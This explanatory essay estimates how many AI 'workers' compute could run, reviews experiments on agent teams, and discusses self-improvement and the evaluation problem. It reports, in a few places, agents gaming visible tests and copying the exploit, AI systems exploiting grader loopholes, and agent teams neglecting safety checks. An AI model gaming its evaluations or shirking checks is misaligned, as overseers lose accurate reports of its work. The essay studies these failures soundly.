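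MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the yearly growth in computing power available for running models (about 2.5 times) by the yearly growth in the efficiency of running them (about 10 times). The "AI population" at a given level of ability could then grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI ever contributed as much to research as people do, it would contribute far more a year later.

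The tenfold growth in efficiency is the weak part of this estimate. One of their two reasons for it is that the price of running models fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. But prices fall partly because chips improve, and the 2.5-fold figure already includes better chips. Their other reason is that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, but this holds only while training budgets keep growing. If efficiency grew threefold instead, the population would grow about 7.5-fold a year. Their conclusion would still hold, because that is far faster than 5%.

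Companies can also use the chips to run fewer copies faster, but each token then takes more chip time. Erdil (2025) modeled this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. When they serve hundreds of requests at once, all the requests share that reading, so each token takes little chip time. Serving only a few makes each request faster but leaves fewer of them to share the reading. A company therefore could not run as many copies as possible and run them at top speed at the same time.

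### From chips to workers

Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run around September 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. The calculation below uses the same method, with a single round number for each quantity.

1. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard unit for comparing AI chips, available for running models.
2. These chips completed about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day, assuming they reached 5–30% of their peak speed.
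3. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 500 billion, the chips could produce 20 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about the same total.
4. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At 300,000, a person's eight-hour day is worth 2.4 million tokens.
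5. Dividing 20 trillion by 2.4 million gives about 8 million workers.

Epoch AI's own median is 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is so wide because every error carries straight through to the result:

| Assumption | Value used | Workers if three times higher | Workers if three times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running the model | 480,000 | 25 million | 2.8 million |
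| Operations per chip per day | 2 × 10^19 | 25 million | 2.8 million |
| Operations per token | 500 billion | 2.8 million | 25 million |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 300,000 | 2.8 million | 25 million |

If all four were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would be about 100,000 or nearly 700 million.

The choice of method matters as much. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. If each GPT-5 token were equivalent to one token of human thought, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. Other forecasters divide computing power by a guess at the brain's computing power, usually 10^15 operations a second, which gives only about 100,000 workers. METR's tests are the best of the three methods because they compare finished work, although only in software.

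Even the central estimate of eight million workers is larger than any human organization. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI companies together have around 10,000. The eight million would complete the 100,000 years of labor in the DeepMind contest in less than a week. An hour's worth of their programming would cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 if an engineer did it.

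But the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. More copies would not have helped with other tasks, and even on the tasks it could do, millions of workers may get in each other's way. The number of workers is better understood as an upper limit on what copying alone could contribute at a given level of ability.

Companies also need many of their chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing power that year about evenly between serving users and research, including training. By the method above, half the year-end total would support about 15 million GPT-5 workers, and all of it would support about 30 million. To run the larger workforce, a company would have to stop developing its next model and turn away its paying customers.

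Long tasks reduce the number of workers further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text all the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from China. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is closer to how agents work. At 2.4 million tokens per working day, this is equivalent to 720 million workers in the first case and 18 million in the second.

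The reason is mostly memory. The chips must read both the parameters and stored results for everything the model has seen so far in that request. Other requests can't share these results. A long job has a long history, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Relating each new token to that history also takes more computation. An estimate that considers only arithmetic, like the one for GPT-5, can therefore be far too high for agents working on large projects. Engineers are making progress on this. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year before November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

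The most serious error would be to assume that each task will keep using the same amount of computing power. If each year the cost per token falls fourfold, but agents take on harder work that triples the tokens used per task, a fixed budget would pay for only a third more tasks than the year before. Genewein and colleagues raise this possibility, especially for contests such as cyber defense, where attackers and defenders both spend more as AI gets cheaper.

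AI tasks may already be getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Some of the growth in demand comes from new users, so these figures don't prove that tasks are getting more expensive. But they mean access to the best models could become more expensive even while the cost of running any particular model falls. The price of a finished piece of work from the best systems is a better measure for tracking these forecasts than the price per token, which can fall for years without making difficult work cheaper.

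### Whether the growth can last

Growth in new AI computing power has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Chip production depends on very few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print their finest features, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI also reports that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory in 2025, and over 90% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors. They can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, so growth has to wait for new factories.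 Chips have also become faster partly by calculating with less precise numbers, but developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little room to go lower.

The leading AI companies can temporarily get around the shortage by taking a larger share of existing chips. Five of them used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million. Taking all of these chips would give the five companies a one-time increase in computing power of about 2.5 times.

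Electricity is a slower constraint. By late 2025, AI data centers could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed for it grows about 1.8-fold. Over five years, that demand would grow about 18-fold. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies can foresee a shortage of sites or power but can't fix it quickly. Local opposition could add to the delay by forcing developers to look for other sites. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that each obstacle to continuing current training trends until 2030 could probably be overcome.

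Money may run short first. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate, about 1.6-fold a year, their spending would grow about tenfold in five more years. The leading AI developers' spending on computing power is growing faster still, by Epoch AI's estimate fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring the annual figure to about $2.5 trillion. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already producing enormous income.

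The build-out is already large enough to matter to the whole US economy. AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total, according to an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that Epoch AI cites. That was more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. Whether this turns out to be a bubble depends largely on whether customers buy enough AI to pay for the investment, and the rapid growth in demand for tokens suggests that so far they do. But companies that borrow to build also depend on lenders' confidence in their prospects.

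MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such limits. In 2025 they expected that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stopped them, and that algorithms would improve about 1,000-fold over the same period. Together, these gains amount to ten million-fold in a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is half the recent rate. Freezing annual spending on chips gives nearly the same result, since better chips and algorithms alone yield 4.5-fold a year. Halving the prediction error would then take about nine years instead of six. The cost of copies would fall almost as fast as before, because the fourfold estimate doesn't assume growth in spending, although algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. A financial crash would therefore delay better systems more than it would slow the fall in the cost of existing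 ones.

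## Testing whether many AI workers make a better organization

If AI copies become cheap enough, millions of them might surpass a large organization of experts, even if each stayed near human level. But how much they achieve would depend on more than their number, because organizations waste some of their labor on meetings, duplicated work and uncorrected mistakes. Experiments have begun to measure how much AI teams waste. So far, teams do much better than single agents on some work that splits easily into separate parts and much worse on some that doesn't, and their clearest advantage is speed.

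### What copies have that employees lack

Because a copy starts with the original's memories, it can join a project without the months of learning a new engineer may need. The company can also pause the copy when there is no work, resume it later, or restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

Copies can also share experience. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can record everything an agent reads and does, then replay the record to other agents or train them on it. If all the agents run the same model, the company can average the parameter changes computed from each agent's experience and apply the result to every copy. In the best case, a thousand copies that worked for one day would each gain a thousand days of experience. In practice they would gain less, partly because many of those days would be alike. A record of another person's or agent's decisions may also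 leave out what they knew at the time, so studying it isn't always enough to learn to make such decisions.

Finally, agents can exchange far more information than people can. Current models can read several books in seconds, while people must compress what they know into speech or short documents. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that this bottleneck is partly an advantage, because it forces people to form the abstractions they use to plan and explain. Machines without it may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to learn human abstractions from human writing, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

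### Central direction and markets

Large companies have many layers of management because one manager can keep track of only a few people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would make it practical to run much larger organizations centrally.

The eight million AI workers estimated for OpenAI in 2025 would produce roughly 20 trillion tokens a day, while a leading model can hold only about a million in its context at once. That is enough for one manager to read 10,000 daily reports of 100 tokens each, so roughly 800 managers could cover the whole workforce and report to one chief executive. This structure would have two layers of management, compared with seven if each manager could supervise only ten workers. However, each report would compress about 2.4 million tokens of work into about 75 words and could easily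 leave out a serious mistake.

In a market, agents would offer services to one another, and auctions and prices would direct them to the most valuable work without any agent needing an overview of the whole system. Genewein and colleagues expect both forms of organization to arise in different situations.

In decentralized systems, agents with different clients may get in each other's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where several users' requests competed for shared resources. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. This result favors central direction where interests conflict, although prices might settle some of those conflicts in a real market.

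### How much of the work can run in parallel

Some steps can't start until others have finished, and extra workers don't help with those. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of adding processors, puts a number on this. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts it to teams of agents:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N × E))

- F is the share of the job that workers can do in parallel.
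- N is the number of workers.
- E is their efficiency, which is 1 if coordination costs nothing and lower if it takes up some of their effort.

Suppose that 5% of a job must be done in sequence and coordination is free. Compared with one worker at human speed, a team would finish the job this many times faster:

| Workers | At human speed | Each ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 168 |
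| 1,000 | 19.6 | 196 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 20 | just under 200 |

The speed-up never exceeds 20 however many workers join, or 200 if each works ten times faster. Beyond the first hundred or so workers, making them faster helps much more than adding others. A company that cut its copies from a million to a thousand in order to run them ten times faster would still finish almost ten times sooner.

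The speed at which each copy thinks matters for the DeepMind contest, in which the AI system may get only one year to the experts' ten. Suppose the longest chain of dependent steps in the project takes people five years. Copies that think at human speed would also need at least five years, even if there were a billion of them. Copies that think ten times faster could finish in six months, unless some steps are experiments that faster thinking can't shorten.

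Coordination lowers these figures. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* gives the example of a code review in which agents can share 80% of the work and coordination reduces their efficiency to 0.8. Two agents finish 1.43 times as fast as one, four agents 2.22 times, eight 3.08 times and sixteen 3.81 times. However many agents are added, the review can't be more than 5 times as fast.

The example assumes that efficiency stays the same as the team grows. If every agent had to talk to every other agent, efficiency would fall quickly, because ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form about 500,000. If the efficiency of a team of N agents fell below 1/N, the team would be slower than a single agent.

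Nobody has established the best team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more each in larger teams. But tokens per agent can fall just because each agent does less of the job, and total token use kept rising as the teams grew. The result is therefore better evidence of when coordination starts to use a lot of tokens than of how large a team should be.

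### Whether copies can correct one another

A group can be more reliable than its members only if they make different mistakes. If eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. A vote among eleven identical AI copies with the same accuracy is still right only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

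Similar judgment can also cause agents to crowd onto the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model saw the same record and had to choose between resources, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. Groups using Sol, an OpenAI model, completed 6.00 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 when each copy also received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The copies chose the most popular option about equally often in both numbered conditions, so the gain came from spreading the choices better within each group. Different numbers also helped groups using Google's Gemini, but not those using Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

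Free communication can make the problem worse. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) set 32 coding agents to work on a hard optimization problem and varied how many of the others' programs and scores each could see. When every agent could see all of them, more than half were soon working on versions of one program, which had only a small lead when the group settled on it. Reaching that point took about twice as long when each agent saw only three or six others. After the fully connected groups stopped improving, the groups with limited visibility gained 5 to 16 times more on a hidden test. Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a company shouldn't let its agents share everything, because doing so reduces the variety that makes a large group useful.

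Human organizations get variety partly from specialists. A company could train a copy of an AI model in a specialty, perhaps on many lifetimes' worth of simulated or recorded experience, then run as many copies of that specialist as it needed. Genewein and colleagues say that specialization in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the specialists are usually one general model given different instructions. Most of the gains may therefore come from working in parallel, and it is still unclear whether similar copies can achieve more than that.

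There are early signs that many AI workers can make a better organization. In *SwarmWorld*, a 2026 experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler, agents shared a simulated world in which they could build on each other's technology. Some became explorers, builders or maintainers although nobody had assigned those roles. Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining many technologies, rather than when the goal was to find a single record-setting one, according to passages quoted in a commentary by Downes (2026). A large company's work is more like the first kind of task. But a division of labor doesn't show that the agents had different skills, and much of the benefit of human specialization comes from differences in skill.

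Teams also need someone to take responsibility for problems. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having the coordinator publish a safety specification did. An organization made of copies of a careful agent may therefore not be careful, although some remedies managers already use seem to work.

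### Comparing teams with single agents

A team usually uses more computing power than one agent, and may perform better for that reason alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by giving a single agent as many steps as a whole team. They tested 260 combinations of models, benchmarks and forms of organization, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each of six benchmarks.

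They compared the single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers together. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. The other two let all the agents debate with one another, or combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
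|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a single agent searched news and company filings one after another and didn't get far with either. A coordinated team searched them in parallel, which raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages used up steps that the task needed.

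Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though one kind of team still gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Losing the advantage on easier tasks matters less for the larger question, because an organization of AI systems would mostly be needed for tasks that one system usually fails.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because nobody compared their answers or took a vote.

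The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The fitted formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best kind of organization in 87% of new cases. The study therefore supports matching the organization to the task, but its results can't be used to predict how a million newer agents would perform.

According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working at the same time the team could finish in about half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents improved performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

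These losses accumulate. If the pattern continued, the gains would be:

- 100 agents would be worth one agent with 9 to 25 times as many tokens.
- 1,000 agents would be worth one with 27 to 125 times as many.
- A million agents would be worth one with about 700 to 16,000 times as many.

The last figure is optimistic for many kinds of work. A million is far beyond the data, and a power law like this one rises without limit, while the gain from adding workers is limited when part of a job must be done in sequence. Even if the figure were right, a collective's ability would still depend on how much one agent gains from thinking thousands of times longer, which nobody can reliably predict.

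*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found a smaller loss from parallel work in competitive programming. With 160,000 tokens per problem, a model that repeatedly checked and revised one solution solved about 49% of problems. It solved about 45% when it wrote several solutions in parallel and chose the best, so the main benefit of working in parallel was again the time saved.

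But a single agent can't keep thinking indefinitely. Once its reasoning fills its context window (the amount of text it can see at once), it has to replace earlier parts with a summary. In an online comment, Ord suggests that teams may become competitive at that point, since each agent gets a fresh window. But the agents would also have to work from summaries of each other's reasoning, so he is unsure how much they would gain. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* makes a stronger case for teams, arguing that models still can't use very long contexts well, so dividing the work among several agents is a way to make more tokens useful.

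Economists find similar losses when they study how research output grows with the number of human researchers, and Clark concludes that AI teams behave much like human ones in this respect. This is surprising, since copies can do many things that employees can't. It suggests that for now an AI collective's advantage over a company lies in its size, speed and cost, not in better organization. The losses don't make the collective weak, and Ord had hoped they would be larger because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

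The losses may also shrink if developers train agents to cooperate, as Epoch AI expects. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large teams will bring dramatic gains in ability. Mollick once expected that people would have to design AI organizations carefully, as they do companies, but he now thinks AI can learn to organize work (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026). If he is right, the experiments from 2025 understate what teams can do. Repeating them with each new generation of models would show whether the losses fall.

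### What large teams have built

Several projects in 2026 used far more agents than these experiments. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. According to ThinkNimble, the copies produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could build a version of the Linux operating system that starts up. No agent was in charge, and each copy claimed a task by writing a text file so that the others wouldn't take it. Some copies had special roles, such as improving performance or writing documentation. Carlini's main contribution was the automatic tests, which ThinkNimble considers more important than the choice of model.

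*The Ensemble Age* reports that the software company Cursor used about 2,000 agents to build a web browser. In July 2026, Cursor published the costs of a second project, in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from scratch. The result was measured with an existing set of tests, according to *Cursor Agent Swarms*. Expensive models planned the work and cheaper ones generally carried it out. Cursor tried several combinations of models and found that quality was similar but costs varied enormously. This specialization is useful because only a small part of a large project may need the best available system.

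These results are impressive, but compilers, browsers and databases already exist. The agents had detailed descriptions of what to build, could test their work against known answers, and had probably learned from similar programs during training. A company developing a new product doesn't have these advantages. The compiler shows that a team of agents can complete a large project, but no one reported what a single agent could have done with the same $20,000, so we don't know whether the team was necessary.

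OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem whose answer was not already known (Davenport, 2026, *It's the Agents, Stupid!*). According to VentureBeat's headline, the agents solved it, but OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data. With so many agents, it is difficult to establish how much people contributed. Davenport thinks that people can keep track of perhaps ten at most.

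### How to run the test

A fair test has to separate the benefit of organization from the benefit of spending more:

1. Choose some tasks that divide easily, such as searching hundreds of documents, and some in which each step depends on the last. Include a large project that mixes the two. Anthropic, for example, had teams spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game whose parts had to work together. All the tasks should be hard enough that one agent usually fails.
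2. Give a single agent the same model, the same tools and as many tokens as the whole team, including those the team spends on messages.
3. Run the same number of agents separately and keep the best result. If the team does no better than this, its advantage comes from having more attempts and not from working together.
4. Repeat the comparison with 4, 16, 64 and more agents, and record both the tokens used and the time taken. Then repeat it with older and newer models.
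5. Score the results on tests that the agents can't see. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, uses two measures that are worth keeping apart, the share of steps a team completes and the value of its best result.
6. Record every hint, correction and restart that a person provides.

Comparing organizations using the same number of tokens shows whether a team is the better organization, but a company with spare chips may care more about what a team can finish by a deadline, however many tokens it uses. A team that uses twice as many tokens could lose the equal-token comparison and still be worth running if it delivers a month's work in two weeks.

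Several signs suggest that a team only looks productive:

- **Its owners report activity instead of results.** A large team of agents made 29,684 changes to the code of an Amazon cloud emulator in three weeks, Willison (2026) reports. That is about 1,400 a day, but the number alone says nothing about how well the program works.
- **Its lead comes from a larger budget.** One research tool built on Claude uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, according to Epoch AI, so a better answer from the team could be due to the tokens alone.
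- **All the agents soon pursue the same idea.** The group then has the costs of a large team and little more variety than one agent.
- **Scores rise only on tests the agents can see.** In Bakker's fully connected groups, once one agent learned to game the visible test, nearly all the others copied it, and more than 90% of the late gains disappeared on the hidden test. This happened in all four of those runs, but in only one of 13 with sparse connections.
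- **Reports of problems become rarer as the team grows.** The work may be improving, or each agent may be leaving the checking to the others. Planting a few known errors and counting how many the team finds would distinguish the two.

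## Judging whether AI can learn what no human expert knows

AI agents have learned mainly from human writing. A model trained to predict what experts write gets the best score by writing what they would write, including their mistakes, so it might learn little that they don't know. Such a model could still work faster than any expert and know many more subjects. But to surpass a research field, it would also have to discover things that nobody in the field knows.

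### The supply of human text

The supply of human writing is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public text worth training on came to about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for its quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so doubling that amount three more times would nearly exhaust the supply. Images and video may last longer, but Genewein and colleagues think people may not produce those fast enough either.

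AI systems can write as much text as anyone wants, but careless training on it makes models worse. In a 2024 experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When they gave the ninth-generation model a passage about medieval church architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

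Much of the damage comes from sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case later generations can't recover it. Each generation also learns its predecessor's errors as if they were true.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid this collapse if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. This makes generated text safer to use, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model trained on its own output learns little that is new unless something separates the good output from the bad.

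### Searching for better answers and learning from them

AI can go beyond human knowledge mainly by repeating a training loop. The system uses extra computing power to find better answers than it would give at first, something checks them, and the developer trains the system on the ones that pass. The improved system then starts the next round.

DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules:

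1. A neural network looks at a position, rates each possible move and estimates who will win.
2. The program explores hundreds of likely continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its ratings move closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the results of the games.
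5. The program plays more games with the improved network, so each search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero began by playing random moves. According to DeepMind's 2018 paper, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. It trained for about nine hours in all, then won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It overtook the shogi program Elmo within two hours and later won 91% of their games. In Go, it needed 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 13 days, it won 61% of its games against a stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero. The times are short partly because 5,000 specialized chips generated the practice games. A single chip would have needed about five years for the chess training.

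DeepMind had already tested the objection about human data with AlphaGo Zero, which also taught itself. The researchers trained another network of the same design to imitate expert players. This network predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day, showing that predicting experts and playing well were different goals.

Search let AlphaGo Zero's network keep improving, because the network combined with search was always a much stronger player that the network could learn from. On the rating scale for Go programs, the network scored 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it could look ahead.

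Language models can learn in a similar way from problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero that was trained like this. The model wrote several answers to each problem, a program compared the final results with known solutions or ran the model's code against tests, and training made the reasoning in the better answers more likely. The model had no human examples of such reasoning to copy at this stage, but its score on a contest for strong American high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

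People already knew the solutions to those problems. To go beyond known solutions, a developer needs a way to check answers that nobody has found before. In mathematics, Lean can check such answers. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

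AI models can also solve new problems in theoretical physics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues built from unpublished results, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026, Raju reported that the best models solved about 60% of them, and by the time the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%. However, physicists had chosen the questions and knew that each had an answer.

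### Whether the training adds new abilities

Some researchers doubt that this kind of reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. They think it only makes models succeed more often at problems they could already solve occasionally. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Many attempts help because even a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

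Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied later that year that longer training did let a small model solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Training could also produce new abilities even if each round only makes rare successes common. Suppose a proof needs five unusual steps, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each. It would complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raised the chance of finding each step to 50%, it would succeed about once in 32 attempts. The proof could then be used as training material itself.

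This is why cheap checks matter. If each check costs a cent, a developer can try a million ideas for $10,000. If each one requires a $10,000 laboratory experiment, the same search costs $10 billion. Fast checks also allow more rounds of training.

A model would still need to check its guesses even if it became better at guessing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes a small "frontier" of conjectures that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. A model that proposes true statements from this frontier will also propose false ones, so it can't make discoveries without risking error. The paper sets a limit on the ratio between true and false proposals.

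The same pattern appears outside mathematics. The historian Benjamin Breen tried new models on unsolved historical problems, such as decoding letters from the 17th century. He found that success depended most on whether someone could clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution (*AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026).

### The evaluation problem

Most of a large organization's work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Experts judging a system better than themselves may accept bad ideas that look convincing. A business plan may produce only one result in five years, while training needs many thousands. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall or corrupt self-improvement.

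A slightly unreliable grader does the most damage when the problems are hard. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones:

- If half the model's answers are correct, about 1% of those the grader accepts are wrong.
- If one answer in 10,000 is correct, a million attempts will contain 100 correct answers and 999,900 wrong ones. The grader will accept about 10,000 of the wrong ones, so 99% of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

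Training on those answers would mostly teach the model to satisfy the grader, so its scores would rise while its work stayed the same or got worse. Developers have repeatedly observed AI systems exploiting bugs and loopholes in automatic graders instead of doing the intended task. DeepSeek anticipated this problem when training R1-Zero and used fixed rules instead of a neural network to judge the model's reasoning. But fixed rules work only for tasks where someone can specify success exactly.

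Genewein and colleagues suggest automating test creation so that tests don't run out or stay at human level. One AI system could set problems for another and earn a reward when the problems are difficult but solvable. A program could also generate patterns of increasing complexity, and the system being tested would have to find the rules behind them. Such tests can get harder indefinitely. It is unclear whether success on them would mean that a system was better at running a hospital or choosing a research program.

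When the rules decide the winner, AI systems can compete without a human judge, and their opponents get harder as the systems improve. AlphaZero trained this way. But a contest measures strength only against the available opponents, which may share a weakness. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by exploiting a blind spot. An amateur player learned the trick and won with it too. KataGo's training on millions of games against itself had not removed the blind spot.

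Contests between arguments are harder still to judge, because a persuasive argument can beat a correct one.

The remaining proposal is to give systems open-ended scientific goals, such as curing a disease or predicting the properties of new materials. The results can be tested against nature, and human ability doesn't limit how good they can be. But success may be rare and slow to confirm, so a system gets little guidance along the way. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, suggests judging a proposed theory by its simplicity and how much it explains, as well as by its predictions. Simplicity and scope would provide earlier feedback, but people would have to decide how to weigh them.

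No single remedy covers all the work of a large organization, so progress above human level is likely to be fastest where answers are easy to check and slower where checking them takes judgment or years of waiting for the outcome.

### The abstraction barrier

A system has to think of an idea before even a reliable checker can test it. Alexander Lerchner, who worked on *From AGI to ASI*, argues that today's systems may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. According to Genewein and colleagues, this "abstraction barrier" would arise because people have already turned the physical world into symbols such as "force" and "energy", and AI systems only learn to combine those symbols. Lerchner thinks that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, and that an experiencing agent must first connect reality to symbols.

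This argument depends on a contested view of the mind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that Lerchner's underlying claim is that consciousness requires particular physical processes, not just the right computation. Someone could accept this and still deny that discovery requires consciousness. A telescope connected to a computer also turns events in the world into symbols. One remedy discussed in the DeepMind report is to have systems form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by interacting with the world, which, as described, doesn't require the systems to feel anything.

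However, the barrier may exist for more ordinary reasons. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, all written before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. Newton published his theory in 1687 and Einstein completed his in 1915. In the 228 years between, many people made observations, ran experiments and taught their successors. A fairer comparison would let the model do these things too. The thought experiment is still useful because it distinguishes knowing many concepts from being able to add new ones.

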